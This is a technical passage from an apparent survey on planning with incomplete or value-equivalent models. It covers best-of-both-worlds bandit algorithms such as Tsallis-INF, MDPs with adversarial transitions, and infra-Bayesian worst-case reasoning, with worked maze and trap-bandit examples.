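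Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A model in which it always leads to a state worth 0.5 gives the same update, although it is wrong about what happens. If the planner also had to predict the average of the squared values, the true model would give 0.5 and the other would give 0.25. Each new policy or function can rule out more models, until only the true one is left. In small test environments, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

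An agent can plan optimally without the true model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that the model only needs to give the correct long-run value of every deterministic policy. Those policies then have the same ranking in the model as in the environment, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

The model can then be wrong about any feature that affects no policy's value, such as the background of an image. But the guarantee can fail if the requirement leaves out even one policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

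*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known system of this kind. MuZero converts each observation into a hidden state and predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not future images. Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's value error, but only for the current policy, which is less than the guarantee requires. When they also trained the model on the values of past policies, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games improved.

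*What model does MuZero learn?* (He and colleagues, 2023) finds that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly, although its search compensates by favouring actions where the model is more accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) finds that MuZero's training objective, as normally used, does not always recover the correct model and value function. It proposes corrections and shows that deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately, but that models with explicit randomness still have an advantage.

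### Filtering out what the agent cannot influence

Some methods drop features that the agent's actions don't affect. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gives the example of a robot with a camera. The robot's position depends on its actions, but the ducks and the changing sunlight in the background do not.

One way to separate the two is to train a model to infer the robot's actions from observations made before and after them. The robot's change of position helps the model infer the action, but the ducks do not, so the model can leave them out. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) proves that a version of this method recovers exactly the part of the state that the agent controls. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that the method can fail when the environment moves in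 cycles, and gives a corrected version.

Planning with only the controllable part is optimal if the remaining features evolve independently of the agent's actions and are irrelevant to control. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) states both assumptions. A feature can affect rewards and still be irrelevant to control. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) identifies conditions under which an agent can split off the reward that it doesn't influence. For example, if an exporter's income is profit from sales plus a currency gain that no decision affects, the gain adds the same amount whichever policy the exporter follows. A traffic light is relevant to control even though the driver cannot change it, because the driver has to know its colour to decide whether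 to stop.

Pendharkar (2026) tested this case in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. Each observation was a 12-by-12 greyscale image with a predictable moving background. A patch in one corner showed a bit that changed at random on every step, whatever the agent did. The agent earned a reward of 1 if its action matched the bit, and 0 otherwise.

Pendharkar trained the same network with six objectives, for 4,000 steps and three random seeds each, and then measured how accurately a simple classifier could read the bit from the network's internal representation. Four of the objectives trained the network to predict future representations or the agent's actions, without using rewards. For those four, the classifier's accuracy was 0.51 or 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. An agent that planned with a representation lacking the bit would earn 0.5 per step instead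 of 1.

Training on rewards as well raised the accuracy to 1.00. Training the network to reconstruct the whole image had the same effect, but also preserved irrelevant features. Enlarging the network's representation hardly improved accuracy under the basic predictive objective. Adding rewards to that objective gave an accuracy of 0.77 even when only 2 per cent of the steps had reward labels. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but the environments were too small and artificial to show how often it does.

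*CF-JEPA* (2026), which plans with the controllable part alone, reports a similar limit. Its method works for background noise but cannot represent something that directly interferes with the task, such as an object blocking the view. Other recent methods keep more than the controllable part. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts features by whether the agent controls them and whether they help predict reward. Its normalized score was 14 per cent higher than the original world model's on tasks without added distractions. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) keeps uncontrollable variables in the model and uses the fact that actions don't affect them to improve learning.

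Success on standard distraction tests is weak evidence that a filter is safe. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) found that some common distractions, including greyscale background videos, add little difficulty. Tests whose distractions are irrelevant by design also cannot show whether a filter discards something the agent needs.

### A door in a maze

All these methods work only if the omitted features make no difference to the decision once the agent knows what the model predicts or takes as input. An incomplete model assumes nothing about the omitted features, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest guaranteed value (the maximin value).

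Suppose an agent models its position in a maze but not a door that sometimes closes. A short route to the exit takes 4 moves, and the third goes through the doorway. A long route takes 10 moves. If the door is closed, the third move fails, and the agent can try again or turn back. If it turns back after one failed attempt, it spends 2 moves reaching the door, 1 on the failed attempt, 2 returning to the start and 10 on the long route, for a total of 15.

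An ordinary position-only model, learned while the door was open, predicts that the agent will always get through, so the agent plans the short route. Under an incomplete model, any attempt to go through may succeed or fail. In the worst case the door never opens and the short route takes at least 15 moves, so the agent chooses the long route. The table shows the average number of moves if neither agent revises its model.

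| Door | Position-only model | Incomplete model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a dead end, away from both routes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Open with probability 1/2 on each attempt | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Open or closed all day, with equal probability | Never arrives on half the days | 10 | 9.5 |
| Closed whenever the agent approaches | Never arrives | 10 | 10 |

When the door is irrelevant, neither agent loses anything, because the worst case for the door doesn't affect the short route. When each attempt has an independent chance of success, the agent needs two attempts on average. The position-only model is then wrong about the doorway but still leads to the best plan, while the cautious agent's trip is twice as long.

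If the door stays open or closed all day, the position-only agent keeps pushing at a closed door because its model predicts that the next attempt will succeed. An agent whose model had learned the average success rate of 1/2 would make the same mistake. The best plan is to try once and turn back if the door is closed, which takes (4 + 15)/2 = 9.5 moves on average. Here the value of standing at the doorway depends on whether the door is open, so a value-equivalent model would have to track the door's state. A filter that keeps only what the agent controls would discard that information.

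A door that closes whenever the agent approaches acts like a wall, which a position-only model can represent. An agent that keeps learning can therefore recover, though possibly slowly. If it estimates its chance of getting through from its past success rate, then after ten successes it would need 101 failures in a row before turning back looked quicker. The agent with the incomplete model takes the long route from the start.

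To use the door, that agent needs a narrower hypothesis that each attempt succeeds with probability at least $p$, whatever happened before. The short route then takes at most $3 + 1/p$ moves on average, which is fewer than the long route takes whenever $p$ is greater than 1/7. But the agent has to try the door to find out whether the hypothesis holds.

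## Algorithms for environments that may be random or adversarial

An agent at the maze door does not know whether chance or an opponent controls the door. Ideally, its algorithm would learn quickly in the first case and be safe in the second. Theorists have studied this problem mainly for bandits. When each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the best algorithms have regret that grows like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. When an adversary chooses the rewards, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. A "best of both worlds" algorithm achieves both rates without advance information about which case applies.

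The standard bandit algorithms are near-optimal for either random or adversarial rewards, but not both. UCB1 always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which gives logarithmic regret if rewards are random but regret proportional to $T$ against an adversary. EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt T$ against an adversary, but its original version explores so much that its regret is of the same order when rewards are random. In *The best of both worlds*, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) asked whether a single algorithm could match UCB1 on random rewards and EXP3 against an adversary.

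### Testing for an adversary

Their algorithm, SAO, assumes that rewards are random until the data contradict this. The version for two arms has three steps.

1. Pick the arms with equal probability until one looks clearly better.
2. From then on, play mostly that arm. If the first step took $\tau$ rounds, pick the other arm on round $t$ with probability $\tau/(2t)$.
3. After each round, check whether the rewards still look random. If not, switch permanently to a version of EXP3.

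If the first step takes 10,000 rounds, the probability of picking the weaker arm falls to 0.005 by round one million, so the checks must work with few samples of that arm. One check requires the estimated difference between the arms to stay close to its value at the end of the first step. Another compares two estimates of each arm's average reward. The first is the plain average of the observed rewards, which mostly reflects periods when the algorithm sampled the arm often, and the second uses EXP3's correction for rare sampling, so that every round counts equally on average. The two estimates diverge if an adversary changes the rewards over time. An adversary that passes all the checks cannot do much damage.

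An arm's gap is the difference between its average reward and the best arm's. For $K$ arms whose smallest gap is $\Delta$, SAO's regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the adversarial case and $K/\Delta$ in the random case, multiplied by powers of logarithms. In the random case the factor is $(\log T)^2$ instead of the optimal $\log T$. Bubeck and Slivkins describe the algorithm as a proof of concept.

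### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018) removed the extra logarithms with *Tsallis-INF*, an algorithm that neither tests for an adversary nor switches strategies. It uses losses (one minus the reward) and repeats three steps.

1. Take each arm's estimated total loss so far, $\hat L_i$, calculated as in EXP3.
2. Choose the probabilities $w_i$ that minimize
$$\sum_i w_i \hat L_i - 2\sqrt t\,\sum_i \sqrt{w_i}.$$
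3. Draw an arm with these probabilities, observe its loss, and update its estimated total.

The first sum favours arms with low losses. The second is the regularizer, a form of Tsallis entropy, which spreads probability over all the arms. Its multiplier comes from a learning rate of $2/\sqrt t$. The multiplier grows more slowly than the lead of an arm that is consistently better, so such an arm eventually receives almost all the probability. The solution is

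$$w_i = \frac{t}{(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If rewards are random, an arm with gap $\Delta_i$ falls about $\Delta_i t$ behind the best arm in total reward after $t$ rounds, so the algorithm plays it with probability roughly $1/(\Delta_i^2 t)$. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 1 per cent after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 per cent after a million. Zimmert and Seldin explain that this is the right amount of exploration, because more would lose too much reward and less would make the algorithm too likely to settle on the wrong arm.

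This calculation is only approximate, and the proof avoids estimating gaps altogether. Jin and Luo (2020), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, give a compact version. Let $R$ be the regret and $w_{t,i}$ the expected probability of arm $i$ on round $t$. Whatever the losses are, the algorithm satisfies

$$R \le B\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\sqrt{\frac{w_{t,i}}{t}}$$

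for a constant $B$ and any choice of arm $i^*$. The adversarial rate follows at once. The square roots of $K$ probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt K$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt t$ is at most $2\sqrt T$, so $R \le 2B\sqrt{KT}$.

In the random case, let $i^*$ be the best arm. Each pull of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ on average, so the regret is also exactly $\sum_t\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Delta_i w_{t,i}$. Writing $R$ as $2R - R$, then using the inequality for $2R$ and the exact formula for $R$, gives

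$$R \le \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Big(2B\sqrt{\frac{w_{t,i}}{t}}-\Delta_i w_{t,i}\Big) \le \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{B^2}{\Delta_i t} \le B^2\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1+\ln T}{\Delta_i}.$$

The second step replaces each term with its largest possible value. Theorists call the argument self-bounding because it bounds the regret in terms of itself. Heavy exploration would increase the regret in proportion to $w$, but by the first inequality the regret can grow only with $\sqrt w$, so the algorithm must have explored little.

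For 10 arms, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, the regret is about 1,240 in the random case and 3,160 in the adversarial case, ignoring constants. Zimmert and Seldin's explicit bounds, for a version with less variable loss estimates, are about 5,400 and 7,700. After ten billion rounds, these bounds are about 8,800 and 635,000, so the advantage of random rewards is modest at first but grows with time.

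The logarithmic rate holds even when rewards aren't random, as long as the gaps are fixed and, in this proof, there is a single best arm. Suppose one route to work is always five minutes faster on average than another, but the traffic on both varies arbitrarily from day to day. A learner that compares plain averages can pick the slower route, because it may have tried the two on different kinds of days. Zimmert and Seldin built an environment of this type in which Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method for random rewards, had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF had logarithmic regret.

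### The risk of exploring too little

These bounds apply to pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that has the highest expected total reward. Expected regret is more demanding because it compares the learner in each run with the arm that did best in that run. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, prove that if a learner's pseudo-regret for random rewards grows more slowly than $(\log T)^2$ by even a small power of the logarithm, some adaptive adversary can make its expected regret grow faster than $\sqrt T$. SAO's squared logarithm is therefore unavoidable for a learner that must also have low expected regret against such adversaries. For a million rounds, $\ln T$ is 13.8 and its square is 191.

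In the proof, arm 1 always gives 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. Auer and Chiang divide time into phases, each three times as long as the one before. A learner with very low regret must play arm 2 rarely, so in some phase it plays arm 2 only a few times. The adversary raises arm 2's probability to 5/8 from that phase on. If the learner plays arm 2 ten times in the phase, any sequence of results is at least about 1/165 as likely as it was before the change, so the learner has an appreciable chance of missing the change. It then falls behind arm 2 by an eighth of the phase's length, which is more than it gained over arm 2 in all earlier phases.

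In runs where the learner does notice, it can switch at the right time and earn more than it would by always playing either arm. Against an oblivious adversary, these gains can offset the losses on average, so pseudo-regret can stay low. An adaptive adversary prevents the gains by making arm 2 worse again as soon as the learner plays it more often.

### Corrupted rewards

Bubeck and Slivkins suggested studying rewards that are random most of the time but adversarial in a few short intervals. Later work measures the interference by the corruption $C$, the sum over all rounds of the adversary's largest change to any arm's loss. Zimmert and Seldin prove that the regret of Tsallis-INF is of order $U + \sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ is the bound without corruption. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. With $U = 1{,}240$, as in the example, a corruption of 1,000 adds about 1,110 to the bound. An earlier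 bound had an extra term of order $KC$, which is 10,000 here.

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) replaces the factor $\log T$ in the corruption term with a logarithm that shrinks as $C$ grows. In the example, this reduces the leading term from about 1,110 to 640 for a corruption of 1,000. For a corruption of 100,000, the term falls from 11,100 to 3,000, which matches the adversarial rate. This combines the two guarantees into a single bound that changes gradually from one case to the other.

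Corruption bounds are less useful when the adversary interferes at a constant rate. Seldin and Slivkins earlier defined a setting in which an adversary can change a fixed share of the observations but can at most halve the gaps. Because the best arm remains clearly best, their modified version of EXP3 can still learn fast. Zimmert and Seldin report that their earlier proof for Tsallis-INF in this setting was wrong, and they leave open whether that algorithm also learns fast here.

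Researchers have since extended the best-of-both-worlds aim to many other bandit problems. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) lists versions for ranking search results and for learners that also see the rewards of related arms. More recent work includes *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026). The latter considers learners that choose several arms at once and adds protection for a baseline.

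### From arms to policies

In a Markov decision process, a policy's loss depends on which states it reaches. Jin and Luo describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability $q(s,a)$ that the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The expected loss is then $\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)$, which has the same form as a bandit algorithm's expected loss, $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$. If the transition probabilities are known, the learner can compute which occupancy measures are possible and choose among them using a regularizer similar to that of Tsallis-INF. Over $T$ episodes, its regret is of order $\log T$ for random losses and $\sqrt T$ for adversarial ones, up to logarithmic factors.

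If the learner has to estimate the transitions, its errors normally add regret of order $\sqrt T$ even when the losses are random. In *The best of both worlds*, Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) subtract a bonus from the estimated loss of rarely tried actions so that the learner explores them. They show that the regret from estimation errors is at most a fraction of the total regret plus a small term, so the self-bounding argument still works. This reduces the regret for random losses to order $(\log T)^2$ when the learner sees only the losses of the actions it takes.

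The constants in this bound are very large. For episodes of 5 steps with 20 states, 2 actions and gaps of 0.1, the bound for random losses becomes smaller than the adversarial one only after about $10^{18}$ episodes, if we ignore constants and the logarithms in the adversarial bound. Until then, the bounds do not show that random losses are easier for this algorithm.

### Why adversarial transitions are harder

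In both of these papers, the adversary can change the losses but not the transitions, so it cannot control the maze door. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gave the first regret bounds for an adversary that controls both. It assumed an oblivious adversary and transitions that make the effect of the starting state fade quickly.

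If the learner observes only what happens in the states it visits, it can need exponentially many episodes. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves this with a kind of combination lock, in which the learner enters one binary digit at each of $H$ steps. If the transitions are fixed, the learner can tell from the state it reaches whether each digit was right, so it can find the combination one digit at a time. If an adversary randomly swaps the state labels in every episode, the learner finds out only at the end whether the whole combination was right. The problem is then as hard as a bandit with $2^H$ arms, which is about a billion for $H = 30$. Regret relative to the best fixed policy must therefore be either exponential in $H$ or proportional to the number of episodes.

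More information would not remove the computational difficulty. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) considers a learner that knows the transitions of a game and sees the opponent's policy after each episode. The opponent chooses from a small known set of policies, whose size is proportional to $H$. Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret of a reasonable size unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

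Some algorithms have regret guarantees that weaken as the transitions depart from a fixed rule. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first such guarantees for corrupted rewards and transitions. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gave bounds in which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound of order $\sqrt T + C$ over $T$ episodes, where $C$ is the total corruption and need not be known in advance. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023), the losses can be fully adversarial, and only corruption of the transitions adds to the bound.

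These algorithms don't help much when an adversary controls the door in every episode. The corruption then grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound, even though the rest of the maze never changes.

### Adversarial transitions at a few steps

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies a model in which an adversary controls the transitions at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode, while the transitions at all other steps follow a fixed but unknown rule. The losses can be adversarial at every step. One of the paper's examples is a communication network with one vulnerable router.

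The adversary can change how often a policy reaches each state, so a policy no longer has a single occupancy measure. Schlisselberg and colleagues separate the part that changes from the part that doesn't:

$$q_k(s,a) = \sum_c \mu(s,a,c)\,\rho_k(c).$$

Here $c$ records the state, action and next state at each adversarial step so far. The factor $\rho_k(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's transitions in episode $k$ produce those next states, given the recorded states and actions. The factor $\mu$ depends only on the learner's policy and the fixed transitions, so the learner can optimize it across episodes. The policy can use the record $c$, for example by taking one route if the door opened and another if it didn't.

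For $K$ episodes, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{K\,S^{2\Lambda+1}A^{\Lambda+1}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. It is exponential in the number of adversarial steps but not in the length of the episode. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and one adversarial step, this is about $1{,}265\sqrt K$, and each further adversarial step multiplies it by about 14. If every step were adversarial, the best possible rate against policies that can use the whole history would be about $10^{13}\sqrt K$.

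These bounds assume that the learner knows which steps are adversarial. If it doesn't, a more general method still works, but its regret grows like $K^{2/3}$. The model also ties the adversary to particular times rather than places, so an agent that can try a door at any of ten steps would have to treat all ten as adversarial.

### Comparison with partial hypotheses

Best-of-both-worlds bandit algorithms interpolate between two descriptions of the whole environment, and corruption bounds measure the environment's total distance from one of them. Neither approach by itself exploits an environment that is perfectly regular in one feature and adversarial in another. Suppose an agent guesses the bits of a copied-bit sequence and treats the guesses 0 and 1 as two arms. If half the bits are ones, each arm is right half the time, so the agent can have zero regret with an average reward of 0.5 per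 bit, below the maximin value of 0.75.

As with the 16 kinds of question, the agent could instead run a separate instance of the algorithm for each kind of round: one for first bits, one for copies of a 0 and one for copies of a 1. On the copied bits, the same guess is always right within each instance, so the gap is 1. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million bits is then about 25 on the copied bits and at most about 1,000 on the first bits. The agent gets the fast rate on the regular feature (the copying) and the safe rate on the first bits, but only because someone divided the rounds correctly in advance.

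The bandit algorithms do exploit a partial regularity when the gaps between the arms' average rewards are fixed but the reward levels are arbitrary. This constraint is a linear equation on expected rewards, so it also defines an incomplete model. If one arm's average reward is always 0.1 higher than the other's, with levels anywhere between 0 and 1, the maximin value is only 0.1. An agent that always pulled the worse arm while its average reward was 0.8 would have no regret relative to this value, whereas Tsallis-INF would move to the better arm and get 0.9. Kosoy's algorithm for imprecise bandits has no guarantee of low regret relative to the best arm.

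One way to combine the approaches would be to require the learner to earn at least the maximin value of every true partial hypothesis in the long run, and also to have logarithmic regret relative to the best action whenever the unmodelled features are random. Another way would be to measure corruption relative to an incomplete model instead of a complete one. Suppose an adversary picks the first bit of each pair, and the copying rule fails in 1,000 of a million pairs. The corruption relative to the rule is 1,000, but relative to any fixed random source for all the bits, it could be proportional to the number of pairs.

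Schlisselberg and colleagues carry out part of this programme, because their environment has an exactly regular part and an unconstrained part. However, they specify only one division between the two parts, instead of learning from a class of hypotheses. They also compare the learner with the best policy in hindsight, which makes an exponential term unavoidable. Appel and Kosoy avoid this term by using the maximin value instead.

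## Is worst-case reasoning about unmodelled features too pessimistic?

The maximin value is a benchmark that an agent can reach even in a hostile environment, but most environments aren't hostile. The main objection to planning with incomplete models has three steps:

1. Most of the features that a model leaves out are indifferent to the agent.
2. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed reward treats those features as hostile.
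3. The agent therefore gives up reward that it could have had.

In the forum thread *Is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning*, one user says that in ordinary experience, when something they don't understand affects the results of their actions, they expect some good luck along with the bad. By contrast, *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes a learner that assumes a malevolent deity, Murphy, controls the environment and wants it to suffer the greatest possible loss. This kind of caution led the agent at the maze door to take 10 moves when 5 would have been enough on average.

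An agent can sometimes guard against the worst case without lowering its expected reward. Someone who picks answers at random in a quiz with five options per question gets 20 per cent right on average, even if the examiner chose the answers to trick them, as long as the examiner can't predict the picks. The objection that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic applies when the agent must choose between an option that depends on the unmodelled feature and a safer one that doesn't.

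### Pessimism within each hypothesis

One reply is that the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, not across all of them. If it has a prior over hypotheses, it can score an action by averaging the action's guarantees under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under a hypothesis with weight 0.9, arm 1 gives at least 0.6 on average and arm 2 at least 0.4. A second hypothesis, with weight 0.1, allows any rewards in the range, so its worst case is 0 for both arms. Each arm's score is the weighted sum of its worst cases, which is 0.54 for arm 1 and 0.36 for arm 2, so the agent chooses arm 1. The second hypothesis doesn't affect the choice because its worst case is the same for both arms.

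This reply is weaker when an unlikely hypothesis allows a large loss for only one action. If the second hypothesis also allowed arm 1 to lose 10 per pull, arm 1's score would fall to 0.54 − 1 = −0.46. A Bayesian who gave a 10 per cent chance to such losses being possible would also multiply by the probability that they occur, whereas the maximin agent treats them as certain within that hypothesis. If the agent has only one broad hypothesis, the reply doesn't help at all.

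### Narrower hypotheses

A learner's guarantee covers every true hypothesis in its class, so including a narrower true hypothesis can raise the agent's guaranteed reward. The lower bound on opportunities had this effect in the two-button example, and a lower bound on the probability that the door opens would have the same effect in the maze.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm in which the learner starts out optimistic. The algorithm is for an imprecise bandit in which unknown linear equations relate the arm to the average outcome. For each arm, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it guesses are possible, and this set starts out empty. The basic version of the algorithm has three steps.

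1. If the guess allows no outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes in the guess.
2. Play the chosen arm for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the guess, enlarge the guess to include it. Return to step 1.

The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, and pessimistic only about the outcomes that hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Pathak point out that if the adversary never uses some of the options open to it, the learner cannot discover those options but doesn't need to. If the environment is not adversarial and never produces the harmful outcomes, the learner may therefore never guard against them.

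For this to work, the class must contain a narrower true hypothesis that the agent can learn. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that traps make some classes unlearnable. Computing time is another limit. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when the arms and outcomes each fill a ball and the constraints are linear. They also prove that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard, so we can't add arbitrary hypotheses and still expect an efficient learner.

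### What credal sets add to regret guarantees

A discussion under a 2025 post by Gelb on credal sets asked whether the ambiguity belongs inside the hypotheses at all. Pathak suggested keeping complete environments as the hypotheses and placing a credal set $C$ of priors over them. If $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)$ is the ordinary regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, the learner would then try to keep

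$$\max_{\zeta\in C}\ \mathbb E_{\mu\sim\zeta}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

small. If $C$ contains every prior, this is the usual worst-case regret over the class. If $C$ contains a single prior, it is Bayesian regret.

Kosoy objected that this does not address unrealizable environments, and Pathak agreed. Every hypothesis would still be a complete model, and the guarantee would still require one of them to be true. In a copied-bit sequence whose first bits come from an adversary outside the class, no prior over the class would help.

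The exchange also clarifies that pessimism about the details a true hypothesis leaves open is hard to avoid. Even when data show which hypothesis is true, they may not settle those details, because the environment may behave differently next time.

### Environments that react

Another reply is that many unmodelled features are people or programs that predict the agent's behaviour or adapt to it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the examples of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave and users who adapt to a recommendation system. Kosoy and Pathak mention agents that run similar source code or can predict each other's actions. An agent that assigns fixed probabilities to the behaviour of such people or programs can be easy to exploit.

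But an environment can react without being hostile. Drivers who anticipate a car's movements usually want to avoid a collision too. Another example is a version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues test. A transparent box contains \$1, and an opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability $a$, taking only the opaque box earns $10a$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10a$, so taking one box is better when $a$ is above 0.55.

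Their agent makes the right choice at every level of accuracy, but it knows the payoffs and the accuracy in advance. It succeeds because it accounts for how its policy affects the prediction, not because it is pessimistic. This reply also does not justify pessimism about features that cannot react to the agent, such as tomorrow's weather.

### Tests with simple bandits

In a workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues present an agent that they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. They test it on two bandit problems that measure the benefits and drawbacks of caution.

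In the interval bandit, an unknown mechanism chooses new reward probabilities on every round. Arm 1's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4 per round. It does so even if arm 1 would have given more reward on every round. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice by noting that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chooses it.

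Each classical agent in this test is certain that the true probabilities lie at one particular corner of the allowed region. An agent certain that they are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1 and may get only 0.3. But the paper acknowledges that an agent with a uniform prior over the region would choose arm 2, just as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The test therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can be harmful, but not that Bayesian agents generally do worse.

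Safety doesn't require an agent to ignore arm 1's rewards either. The earlier bound limits EXP3's regret here to about 167 over 10,000 rounds. Arm 2 always offers at least 0.4 on average, so EXP3 earns at least 0.383 per round whatever the mechanism does. If arm 1 always pays 0.7 on average and arm 2 pays 0.4, EXP3 earns at least 0.683, while the infra-Bayesian agent still earns 0.4.

The trap bandit also has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. In a safe world, neither arm has this trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but none to whether the world is risky. The table gives the median regret relative to an agent that knows the true world.

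| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior for risky | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6 to the expected regret, so the two cautious agents typically pull it once. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling it because only a catastrophe can prove that the world is risky. Thompson sampling, which explores more, does little better with the same prior (median regret 595.2).

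In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm on 99 of 100 rounds. It gets no evidence that the world is safe, because the worse arm behaves identically in both kinds of world. Its regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian with a correct prior.

The stakes determine how wrong a prior must be to do serious damage. Once a Bayesian knows which arm pays more often, pulling it gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so the Bayesian should avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A prior of 5 per cent would still lead to caution, despite being far from the true 99 per cent. The experiment's prior of 1 per cent is too low to do so.

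Neither test gives the agent a class of several partial hypotheses, so the tests don't show how much narrower hypotheses would help. In the trap bandit, narrower hypotheses could lead to a catastrophe, because a learner that optimistically tried the hypothesis "this world is safe" would pull the arm that may be trapped. Even in a risky world, it would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 pulls without a catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly, and that they have not yet extended the implementation to large hypothesis classes or continuous states.

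### Rectangular sets

How much worst-case reasoning lowers the guaranteed reward also depends on how a hypothesis connects one step to the next. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent gets 1 if the first toss is heads and another 1 if the second toss is tails. If the probability of heads is the same $p$ for both tosses, the expected total is $p + (1-p) = 1$. If an adversary can choose a new probability for each toss, it chooses 0.3 and then 0.7, and the guaranteed expected total falls to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

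The two hypotheses allow the same probabilities for each toss taken alone, but they can lead to different decisions. An agent that could choose a guaranteed 0.8 instead would take the coin bet under the first hypothesis and refuse it under the second.

The set that allows a new bias for each toss is rectangular, meaning any choice it allows at one step can be combined with any choice it allows at another. If we plot the first bias against the second, the allowed pairs fill a square, while the pairs for a fixed bias lie on its diagonal. The adversary's best choice, (0.3, 0.7), is a corner of the square off the diagonal.

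For robust Markov decision processes, *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a rectangular set as a product of independent sets, one for each state and action. Its example of a non-rectangular set has a single budget for the total departure from a central model. Limiting how far the coin's bias can move between tosses has a similar effect. If the limit is 0.1, the guarantee is 0.9.

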